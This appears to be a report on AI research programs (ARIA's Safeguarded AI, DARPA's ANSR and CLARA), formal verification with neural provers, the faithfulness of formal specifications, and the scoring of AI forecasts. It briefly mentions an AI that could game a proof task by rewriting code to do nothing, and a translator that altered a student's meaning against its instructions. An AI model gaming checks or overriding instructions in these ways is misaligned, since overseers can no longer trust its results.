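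Now suppose both generators draw fuel from one pipe, which freezes 1 time in 1,000. The real risk of a blackout is then about ten times the limit. The verifier still accepts the plan, because the proof is correct for a world model that leaves out the pipe. The safety of the grid depends on whether the people auditing the model notice the omission.

Dalrymple wanted AI assistants, supervised by experts, to write these models for each application in a language that ARIA's researchers would design. As a reason not to have people write them by hand, he cited Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that researchers should not build their own simple picture of the world into AI, because the world is endlessly complex. Cyc's staff, by contrast, had tried to list what exists. ARIA's plan depended on a forecast that general-purpose AI would soon be good enough to relieve the knowledge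 acquisition bottleneck.

Each part of the program had to answer a particular doubt:

| Part | Doubt | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | A tool that experts without mathematical training can use to write models and specifications |
| Machine learning | AI that provably meets a specification cannot compete | A learned controller, in simulation, that has proven safety limits and outperforms uncertified ones |
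| Applications | Nobody would use such a system | An organization that runs one in production |

ARIA wanted at least one demonstration by the end of the program in a field where full use would be worth billions of pounds, such as balancing a power grid or managing a supply chain. The program's budget was £59 million. Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI* advertised up to £3.5 million of that for the first year of the theoretical work, across 10 to 16 awards.

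### ARIA changes the plan

ARIA (2025) invited bids by 1 October for the main phase of the machine-learning work, to run from early 2026 until the program ended in late 2027. It then canceled the competition. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), a November interview, Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, were consistent with this. He no longer saw much value in paying a special team to develop abilities that general models would probably soon acquire anyway.

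Dalrymple had expected that ARIA would probably reject all the bids, but he had not considered that the agency could simply stop. The chief technology officer suggested it, Dalrymple agreed, and the chief executive approved. The £18 million for machine learning went to the tools instead.

*Safeguarded AI*, the program's main web page, reports that ARIA then dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved the main focus to cybersecurity. The gatekeeper had made most sense if companies kept their most dangerous models away from the public and offered them only through protected channels. According to ARIA, the speed of progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might do this.

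Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program from the start, then took over as director. In May 2026 her new plan, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, gave another reason for the change, that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program now aims to let large groups of AI agents write software along with machine-checked proofs that it meets its specification. Dalrymple's favorite first example was a firewall that would protect connections between power stations or water systems by controlling which network traffic may pass.

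ARIA has a good precedent in HACMS, a DARPA program that showed in the 2010s that formally verified software on real aircraft, including a manned helicopter, could withstand determined attackers. Kathleen Fisher, who ran HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. Proofs took far more effort as the software grew, and ARIA expects AI to do most of that work.

But a firewall is much easier to guarantee than a power grid, because its world model mostly describes other software, while a grid's must include weather, fuel pipes and people. Ammann keeps physical systems as a later goal, and ARIA continued its first round of such projects to their scheduled end. One group interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built models of how it works. ARIA's updates so far describe tools, theory and early studies like this one, but no certified controller in production. The program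 may end without settling whether such a controller could beat an uncertified one.

By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed some of the theory teams as closed and others as active, and the agency was still taking bids to build verified security software. Ammann also listed open questions about the new plan, including whether leading models will remain steerable through 2030. This matters because people will depend on those models to help write the specifications that the proofs refer to.

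### How far each program can change its method

| Program | What is fixed | What the teams can choose | What the agency has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANSR | Deep integration of symbols and learning | The architecture and the kind of symbols | No change of method announced |
| CLARA | Logic inside both training and use | Which techniques to combine, and the application | Started in 2026 |
| Safeguarded AI | Models, specifications and checkable proofs | How to build the models and find the proofs | Canceled the machine-learning part and moved most applications to cybersecurity |

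DARPA gives ANSR's teams a lot of room within the hybrid approach. It called the training loop only a notional example and promised "maximum flexibility", but it required a hybrid. If the final exercise showed that an ordinary network with a simple checker did the job as well, DARPA could learn from the result, but no team would have been assigned to build that system. ICOT had similar freedom when it replaced Prolog with KL1 and kept logic programming. CLARA is stricter, because it rules out combining a language model with an outside reasoner before anyone has compared the two designs.

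ARIA changed more and faster, moving nearly a third of its budget after about a year of surprising progress in AI. It based the decision on its own expectations and outside measurements. It could do this because Dalrymple's plan treated the AI that produces the proofs as replaceable, so better general models helped the program instead of competing with it. For ANSR, the same progress raised the standard that a hybrid has to beat.

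ARIA did not question its choice of proofs. Its aim was a mathematical guarantee, which requires them, so a cheaper way to make a grid controller safe, such as long supervised trials like Waymo's, would fall outside the program. The program's flexibility also makes it harder to judge, because an agency that rewrites its goals when circumstances change can always come close to meeting the latest version. ARIA has kept the 2024 plan online, so anyone can still compare the outcome with the controllers and production systems it first set out to demonstrate.

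## Neural networks combined with proof checkers

ANSR builds symbols into the learning process, but the hybrid with the best record so far keeps the two separate. A neural network proposes a proof, and a program with no learned weights accepts or rejects it. This program is part of a proof assistant, software in which people or machines write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Most AI work in mathematics uses the proof assistant Lean. Rocq, formerly called Coq, is more common for proofs about software.

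### The loop on a small theorem

This Lean code states that the sum of two even numbers is even, and proves it:

```
theorem even_sum (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ m, a = 2 * m) (hb : ∃ n, b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exists m + n
  omega
```

The first three lines are the statement. The symbol ∃ reads "there is", so `ha` is the assumption that a is twice some number m, `hb` is the same for b, and the claim is that a + b is twice some number k. The last four lines are tactics, commands that each change what remains to be proved. A network might find them like this (the run is invented):

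1. Lean displays the assumptions and the goal. The network proposes the two `obtain` lines, which give the halves of a and b the names m and n. Lean accepts them.
2. The network has to supply a value for k and proposes m × n. The goal becomes a + b = 2 × (m × n).
3. The network proposes `omega`, a built-in procedure for simple arithmetic. It fails, and Lean returns an error. The guess for k works when a and b are both 4, but not when they are both 2.
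4. The network goes back and proposes m + n. This time `omega` succeeds, and nothing remains to be proved.

This is the backtracking search of Prolog, except that a network chooses which branch to try.

As the tactics run, they build a complete proof in Lean's basic logic, and a small program called the kernel checks that proof from scratch. Even if `omega` has a bug or the network has learned nonsense, the kernel rejects any proof with a step that does not follow. A user therefore only has to trust the kernel, the computer it runs on, and the first three lines. Wrong guesses waste only computing time, so a network that is right once in a thousand tries can still be useful.

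### Loose and deep coupling

The network and the checker exchange only text, so an engineer can replace the network with a better one without weakening the checker's guarantee. ARIA's Safeguarded AI planned to use its verifier the same way, but DARPA's CLARA forbids such loose coupling.

DARPA has a reason to want more than a network paired with a proof checker, since a checker cannot help a network that never finds a good proof. The method also requires a precise statement of the task and time to try again. A drone flying over a city has neither, so the method's success in mathematics, where both are available, is only weak evidence against the approach of DARPA's ANSR program.

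Some successful systems couple the two parts more tightly than the example does. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in January 2024, leaves most of the reasoning to a symbolic engine that derives every consequence it can from a diagram. When the engine gets stuck, a language model suggests an addition to the diagram. For instance, the engine alone finds no proof that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. The language model suggests marking the midpoint of the third side, which splits the triangle into two with matching sides, and the engine finishes the proof.

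DeepMind tested AlphaGeometry on 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads. It solved 25, and an average gold medalist would have solved about 26. Without its neural network, AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine solved 14, or 18 with human-written rules for adding points and lines.

DeepMind's AlphaProof also uses the checker for training. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two networks. One translates problems from ordinary language into Lean, and the other proposes tactics and receives a reward of 1 for a complete proof and 0 otherwise. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the first network translated about a million problems, so people did not have to write them in Lean. A mistranslated problem does little harm at this stage, because the second network can still practice on it. When a problem is hard, AlphaProof generates variants of it and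 trains on those before trying again.

### The Olympiad as a test

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. It is a good test of AI methods because the problems are new every year and the rules do not favor any technique. DARPA's 1971 speech program had the same advantage.

In July 2024 AlphaProof and a second version of AlphaGeometry together solved four of the year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. They scored 28 of 42 points, a silver medal and one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the systems needed up to three days for some of them, while contestants get nine hours in all. Still, this hybrid was the first AI system to reach medal level.

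The hybrids' lead lasted a year. In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points at the maths Olympiad, enough for a gold medal (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Both companies used general language models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contest's time limit and without Lean. Aristotle, a formal system from the start-up Harmonic, also solved five of the six problems that year, with proofs in Lean.

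| Year | System | Formal tools | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Lean and a geometry engine | 28 of 42 |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's language models | None | 35 each |
| 2025 | Harmonic's Aristotle | Lean | Five of six problems |
| 2026 | RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | None reported | 42 |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | None reported | 42 |

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, RedNote and Huawei, announced perfect scores. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* ("Caught Up with People") (2026), only seven of the 666 human contestants did the same. The companies received the problems after the students had finished, and RedNote said that its tests forbade human help. RedNote calls its system a large language model. The article also reports that an investor, Deedy Das, gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math,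 and that all four scored 42. Of these four companies, only Axiom Math is known mainly for proving theorems in Lean.

So a system does not need a symbolic part while it is solving Olympiad problems. Anyone who predicted from the 2024 silver medal that hybrids would stay ahead would have been wrong within twelve months, because general language models improved so quickly. Proof checkers may plausibly have helped to train those models, since trial-and-error training needs some way to tell right answers from wrong ones, but companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to judge how much the checkers contributed.

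The ordinary-language systems still need someone to check their proofs. At the Olympiad, experienced graders read six proofs of a few pages each. Research proofs are harder to check. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, and reviewers found a gap that took about a year to repair. The version published in 1995 was 129 pages long.

In September 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, finished the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians led by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been working on the same task since 2024.

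No one will read all 13 million lines, but a reader needs to check only the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians already knew the theorem was true, so the checker added certainty, and the network made that certainty practical to obtain.

### What Anthropic and Theorem proved

Proofs about software have traditionally taken even more effort. The operating system kernel seL4 took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. In October 2026 Anthropic and the start-up Theorem published proofs, written by Claude, about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which other programs use for jobs such as compressing files. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible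 at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the project.

Every proof needs a specification, and Anthropic and Theorem avoided writing any by hand. They started from fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Each test has a harness, a short program that passes the random bytes to the library. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the steps:

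1. A compiler turns the library and one harness into a single program for RISC-V, an open processor design. It adds checks that make the program crash on any invalid memory access.
2. Software automatically writes the theorem that this program never crashes.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, typically about 600,000 lines long, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The software then writes a new theorem about the patched program, and Claude proves that one.

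Claude could have made step 4 easy by rewriting a program so that it did nothing. To discourage this, Anthropic and Theorem penalized patches, gave credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and audited every change.

They proved theorems for 239 harnesses. Each one guarantees that for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition that the code itself tests). The limits matter as much as the guarantee:

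| | The proofs cover | They do not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Use of the library | The calls that the harness makes | Other calls, or the same calls in another order |
| Behavior | Crashes, memory errors, failed assertions | Wrong results that no assertion tests |
| Program | One thread, with all its code in a single file | Several threads, or code loaded while the program runs |
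| Machine | A mathematical model of RISC-V and Linux | Faulty hardware and other processors |

The limit on processors is already loosening. In the same month, the security company Zellic announced a similar proof for the x86 processors found in most PCs and servers (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*).

The project also found hundreds of bugs, including some that random testing would probably have missed because only inputs of tens of megabytes trigger them. This result doesn't depend on how much the theorems cover.

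The mathematical model of the machine can be wrong too. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how researchers and AI agents verified xv6, a small teaching operating system. They found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the standard RISC-V model that their theorems relied on. The proof checker cannot detect such a mistake, just as a verifier could not detect a fuel pipe missing from the model of a power grid.

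### A correct proof about a faulty library

Lim and colleagues, who work on fuzz testing at the National University of Singapore, argue that a harness makes a poor specification. They illustrate this with a small library they wrote, which opens a stream of data, reads pieces of it and closes it. The read function should never return more than the bytes that remain, but it mistakenly compares the request with the total length of the stream.

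The usual harness opens the stream, reads up to 64 bytes once and closes it. On the first read, the remaining bytes are the whole stream, so the mistake makes no difference, and the theorem that this program never crashes is true. But another program might read 40 bytes at a time from a 64-byte stream. Its first read ends at byte 40. The second should return the last 24 bytes, but the library checks the request against the stream's full length of 64 bytes, so it copies 40 bytes and runs 16 bytes past the end. Attackers exploit errors of this kind to steal data from memory.

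Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the libraries in the Anthropic project and found that a harness used, on average, 22.1 percent of the functions its library offers. For cJSON, a popular library for reading structured data, the figure was 6.5 percent. A bug in a function that no harness calls does not affect the proofs.

The proofs are still useful because they replace many random tests with certainty about every input in range. But a "verified" label could mislead a programmer who uses the library in a different way. Keles, a researcher who is very optimistic about the technique, similarly complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that people mean many different things when they call a system formally verified.

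### "Drive safely" and "be honest"

Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and "this program never crashes" takes little more. But much of what people want from AI has no agreed formal statement. A rule for "drive safely", for example, has to allow some risk, because any moving car could cause a collision, and people disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

Engineers have written formal rules for parts of driving. In 2017 Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, published one for the distance a car should keep from the car ahead:

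d = v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the car's speed, u the speed of the car ahead, t the reaction time, a the most the car might accelerate before it reacts, b the braking it is sure to achieve, and B the hardest the car ahead might brake. Suppose both cars travel at 30 meters per second, the reaction time is one second, a is 2 meters per second squared and B is 8. The safe distance is 103 meters if b is 4 and 60 meters if b is 6. A computer can prove that a car keeps the distance d, but people have to choose b, and rain changes it. The formula also does not cover a ball that rolls into the road, where a careful driver expects a child to follow.

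"Be honest" is harder to define formally. Software can check a system's statements against a database, but an honest speaker can be mistaken, and a dishonest one can mislead people using only true statements. A definition would have to refer to what the system believes, which researchers cannot yet reliably read from a network's weights.

### Can people extend the specifications?

Lim and colleagues think so, at least for software libraries. They propose harnesses that turn the input into an arbitrary sequence of calls and skip only the calls that break the library's own rules, such as reading from a stream after closing it. A proof about such a harness would hold for every program that uses the library properly, and in the example with 40-byte reads, attempting the proof would expose the bug. AI agents wrote the harnesses for the 29 libraries from the code and documentation, and people reviewed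 them. On average, the harnesses use 89.3 percent of each library's functions.

Nobody has yet proved theorems about these new harnesses, which Lim and colleagues released as a challenge. The proofs will be harder because they have to describe every state a library can reach after any number of legal calls. The team also left out two of the most important security libraries, OpenSSL and Mbed TLS. Each offers more than 2,000 functions, and a harness for one of them would be too large for people to review properly. The number of statements that people have to get right grows with the system, and Strategic Computing's planners faced a similar problem when they wanted 30,000 rules.

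Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, agree that the bottleneck has moved from finding proofs to writing specifications, but they think specifications are useful even without a full proof. Writing one forces people and models to state their assumptions, which often exposes bugs, and the specification can then be used as a reference for ordinary testing. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells this kind of work, but the hundreds of bugs in the Anthropic project support their argument.

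People can also test a specification against the thing it is supposed to describe. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации* ("Anthropic Develops a Technique for Formal Verification") (2026) reports that Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a written definition of how Python behaves. The project then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed 99.95 percent of the time, and the rest were known edge cases. This test was possible because a standard Python interpreter already exists, whereas a specification of "drive safely" can only be compared with human judgment.

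### How often formal statements miss the meaning

If AI can write both specifications and proofs, people may only need to describe what they want, so it is important to know how often a formal statement differs from the intended one. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example based on the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. Roughly, the function is at least as high at some point x in the set as it is at every point y. One faulty version swaps the order and states only that for every y, the function is at least as high at some x as it is at y. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, and it is trivial to prove because x can be y. A pilot study in the same paper found some change of meaning in 19 percent of formal statements that software had produced from graduate-level analysis.

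*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an AI agent's Lean translations of 227 statements from university textbooks kept the original meaning. The agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, produced well-formed Lean for 87.2 percent of the statements, but two other checks, both by language models, accepted only 57.7 percent as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the difference, 23.8 of 29.5 percentage points, was due to real errors. Lean's error messages were part of the cause, because they helped the agent produce more statements that Lean would accept, but nearly half of these additional statements failed the checks for faithfulness.

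Newer models did far better. With a single attempt and no tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 83 percent of their statements accepted by the GPT-5.2 judge, against 21 percent for GPT-5.2 itself. A review of the 54 well-formed statements the judge rejected found only four real errors, or about 1 percent of the two models' 454 attempts. The judge may have missed other errors, and Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, though Zhang and colleagues had first checked the review method against human verdicts. These doubts can't account for such a large improvement.

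People make such mistakes too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had AI agents audit 161 small programming problems, each with a human-written specification in Lean. The agents found 80 of the specifications arguably wrong, and the creators of the problem set reviewed and accepted all of these findings. In 13 more cases, the English description had several reasonable readings, and the agents had formalized a different one from the human-written specification. The best agents wrote arguably valid specifications for up to 98.8 percent of the problems, although this figure rests largely on the agents' own judgment.

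For small, clear tasks, then, current models probably write specifications at least as accurately as people do. Their remaining errors may be more common when the text they are translating is itself wrong. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean to check them. Experts found that it had changed the meaning of 2 percent of the correct steps but 18 percent of the incorrect ones. In 12 cases a student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, and Lean would not accept the statement as written. The system corrected the slip, although its instructions were to preserve the student's meaning even when the student was wrong. An engineer who relies on such a translator could describe a faulty design and receive a valid proof about a corrected version.

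## Scoring the old programs as forecasts

The programs of the 1980s made enough dated promises for a rough score, with capability forecasts and method forecasts counted separately.

### Rules for the score

Old forecasts are hard to grade. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to measure the accuracy of forecasts made ten or more years ahead but could learn little. Forecasters had often worded their claims too loosely, and evidence about the outcomes was missing. Few had stated how confident they were, and there was usually no simple baseline for comparison. The plans of the 1980s have all four faults. Fixed scoring rules help with the loose wording, and histories of the programs supply much of the evidence, but nobody can now recover how confident the planners were.

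The rules used here are:

- A milestone counts only if it names a task that a machine would do for someone. Targets for speed or size, such as LIPS or the number of rules, do not count.
- The date is the planners' own. Where they gave none for the task, it is the program's last year.
- "On time" means that someone's system did the task by that date or within a year of it. "Late" means that one has done it since. "Not yet" means that there is no public sign of such a system in service.
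- The planned method scores a hit only if it was the method that first did the task.

Question marks in the table show doubtful cases. Cyc is included although it belonged to an industry consortium.

| Program | Task | Date | Planned method | Capability | Did that method deliver it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Translate Japanese and English with 90 percent accuracy | 1992 | Logic programming | Late | No |
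| Japan | Recognize continuous speech with 95 percent accuracy | 1992 | Logic programming | Late? | No |
| Japan | Converse with ordinary users and give expert advice | 1992 | Logic programming | Late | No |
| US | Recognize sentences from 10,000 words, any speaker | 1992 | Template matching, phonetics | On time? | No? |
| US | Find information in text, 15,000 words, 95 percent accuracy | 1993 | Hand-written knowledge | On time? | Yes? |
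| US | Reconnaissance by vision in a changing scene | 1992 | Knowledge-based recognition | Not yet | No |
| US | Drive 50 km across country | 1992 | 6,500 rules | Late (2005) | No |
| US | Advise a fighter pilot in combat | 1992 | Five expert systems | Not yet? | No? |
| US | Track a fleet's readiness and compare forces | 1993 | Expert systems | On time | Yes |
| US | Infer an enemy's intentions and write the battle plan | 1993 | Expert systems | Not yet | No |
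| Britain | Take dictation from more than 20,000 words | 1989 | Unclear | Late | – |
| Cyc | Learn common knowledge by reading online text | 1994 | Knowledge entered by hand first | Late | No |

### The hit rates

Three of the twelve capabilities came on time (25 percent). The planned method delivered two of the eleven tasks for which the method is clear (18 percent). Judged by the planned dates, the forecasts of capabilities and of methods did about equally badly.

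The capability forecasts later did better than the method forecasts. Nine of the twelve capabilities have now arrived. The method is unclear for one of them, from the British dictation project, and only two of the other eight came by the planned route. A capability forecast with no deadline will eventually come true if the task is possible. But logic programming and hand-written rules had the same extra decades, and other methods succeeded first.

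The doubtful cases matter a great deal in so small a sample:

| Coding | Capability on time | Planned method delivered |
|---|---|---|
| As in the table above | 3 of 12 (25%) | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| Strict | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Generous | 5 of 12 (42%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| As in the table, plus ICOT's three speed targets | 6 of 15 (40%) | 5 of 14 (36%) |

A strict scorer would call DARPA's speech recognizers a year late and would hold the language programs to the vaguer objective of "substantive understanding", which nobody can show they met. That scorer would also treat the two fleet milestones as one, since DARPA had planned one system, and count it as a miss. A generous scorer would credit Japan with the American progress in speech and accept the official verdict on the pilot's aid. When scoring methods, the generous scorer would also count the speech recognizers as a partial success for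 phonetics, because their statistical models were built on phones.

Counting ICOT's speed targets raises both rates about as much as the generous coding does, although meeting those targets did not let computers do anything new for their users. Scoring a research program by all of its published milestones therefore tends to overrate it.

Even without the doubtful cases, twelve milestones are too few to prove much. If they were a random sample from a large set of similar forecasts, three hits would be compatible with a true hit rate from about 5 to 57 percent. For the methods, the range is about 2 to 52 percent. The ranges overlap almost entirely, so the table cannot show that either kind of forecast was more likely to come true on time.

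### Which way the sample leans

The twelve are also not a random sample, since three came from one Japanese committee and seven from one DARPA plan. The programs were not independent, so a single mistaken belief about rules could produce several misses. The table probably contains three or four separate judgments about method.

The planners also had a reason to promise too much. DARPA chose its three applications partly because each would demand an "aggressive but feasible" level of ability, and planners who aim for that should expect to miss some targets. Later budgets depended on progress, which encouraged early, visible milestones. For the land vehicle, the researchers' own estimates were more cautious than the schedule. A low hit rate therefore partly reflects salesmanship. That motive explains the early dates better than it explains the choice of methods, though a fashionable method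 also helps to sell a plan.

People remember failed forecasts better than successful ones, and sometimes as worse than they were. Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the sources of several famous predictions. Herbert Simon is often quoted as writing in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. A 1970 magazine article reported that Marvin Minsky promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article got basic facts wrong, including Alan Turing's first name.

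The records of Strategic Computing also have gaps. According to Roland and Shiman, DARPA official Howard Frank withdrew support for their history because he thought a favorable book would look like a whitewash and the agency's enemies would use an unfavorable one. The historians found better documents in the garages, attics and basements of former employees than in DARPA's files. Most of the veterans they interviewed believed the program had made a historic contribution, though they disagreed about what its goals had been. The interviews may overstate the program's achievements, which popular memory of the period understates.

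### What studies of past forecasts found

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published the best-known study of AI predictions. It started with 257 predictions, of which 95 gave a usable date for human-level AI. More than a third of those 95 dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates looked much like everyone else's.

Muehlhauser examined a related collection of 65 forecasts and found it too narrow to support strong conclusions. About 70 percent came from three groups: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists who met in the 1990s, and 23 from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. He counts 29 others, but that would bring the total to 75, so the correct number is probably 19. Contractors for a research institute with ties to those futurists gathered the forecasts, and a search among machine-learning researchers might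 have found quite different ones.

Only three of the 65 predictions date from 1971 to 1992. Hans Moravec made two of them and David Waltz the third, and both men extrapolated computing power until it matched their estimate of the human brain's. None had much to do with expert systems. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about useful programs for narrow jobs. That fits DARPA's plan and the British companies well, but it fits Japan's public promises less well. Studies of when people expected human-level AI provide very little evidence about how well governments forecast methods.

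A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists found more caution than the famous quotations suggest. Twenty-seven percent expected machines to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent later than that. The median forecast therefore fell between 1992 and 2022, much later than the one Minsky supposedly made.

More recent forecasts are easier to grade because they were written to be graded. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, it could score 69 of them (Open Philanthropy, 2023). *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) summarizes an earlier analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress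 than occurred.

Since then, forecasts have often put advances too late. Progress in language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023, according to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Adding a decade to every date, as the 1980s table might suggest, would have worked badly in those years.

### Forecasting from a measured trend

The most influential AI forecasts of 2026 start from measurements by METR, the nonprofit whose results had influenced ARIA. METR times skilled people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds on 50% of attempts.

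Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain how METR calculated the horizons in the version of its chart that ran until May 2026. It had 228 tasks. Typically about four engineers attempted each one, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29 percent of the tasks there was no usable measurement, and an expert's figure took its place. METR then fitted a curve for each AI system:

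log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

Here p is the system's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects its ability, and β sets how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50 percent, the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β. If α is 6 and β is 1, the horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. The system would succeed on about 73 percent of 32-minute tasks and 27 percent of 128-minute tasks. A later system with an α of 7 and the same β would have a horizon of 128 minutes.

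METR plots each system's horizon against its release date. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had been about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models had since reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. At that rate the horizon would grow tenfold in a year, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027.

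The growth rate is much more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

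Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the growth either, but they found that equal steps on the chart are not equally hard. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as difficult for AI systems as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way a thermometer does, so claims that progress is "exponential" describe the measure and may not describe the ability.

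Even people who know the chart well have trouble forecasting from it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead. METR's November figure was 27 hours, close to her original forecast. The comparison is loose, because METR had changed the tasks and the year was not over, but it shows how much a forecast can depend on the tasks used in the measurement.

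Cotra also doubted that the idea of a time horizon works for very long tasks. A person cannot usefully split an hour of debugging among several colleagues, but a month-long project usually divides into smaller jobs. So an AI system that can reliably do two weeks of work might be able to run projects of any length, and a horizon of a year would then mean little more than a horizon of a month.

### Does a trend avoid the old mistake?

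A forecast based on METR's trend does not depend on a particular method, so it cannot fail the way the bet on logic programming did. If a new technique replaced neural networks next year and the time horizon kept doubling, the forecast would still be right. People can also check it every few months, whereas DARPA's last vision objective was nine years away.

Assumptions about method can still enter a forecast through its growth rate. In early 2026 *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, attributed the faster recent growth to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once that training used a sizable share of computing budgets. Such a forecast depends on how long one method can keep improving. The slowdown had not appeared in METR's November figures.

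The choice of growth rate makes a large difference within a year. According to Cotra, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. At one doubling every seven months, a 27-hour horizon would grow to about 90 hours in a year instead of 270. DARPA's 1983 forecast of processor speeds failed because the growth rate changed.

A more serious risk is that the trend measures the wrong thing. A program can check the answers to most of METR's tasks, and trial-and-error training works best on such tasks. METR also tried tasks that need judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI ability, but METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR did find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so the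 gap may be temporary.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the trend with what OpenAI and Google had reported about their own staff's use of AI. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the task lengths projected from benchmark scores were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The companies may count tasks and successes differently from METR, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but only a very large difference in counting could explain a gap of that size.

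ICOT's LIPS targets had the same weakness. METR's time horizon is a much better measure because a system has to complete a task to score. But the horizon could still double on schedule while systems improve more slowly at the work people care about most, such as choosing a research direction.

### The disagreement of November 2026

Two groups published opposing views on 10 November 2026. One was the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario "AI 2027". In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without AI, even if those researchers were the best in the world. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts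 at virtually every task before 2028.

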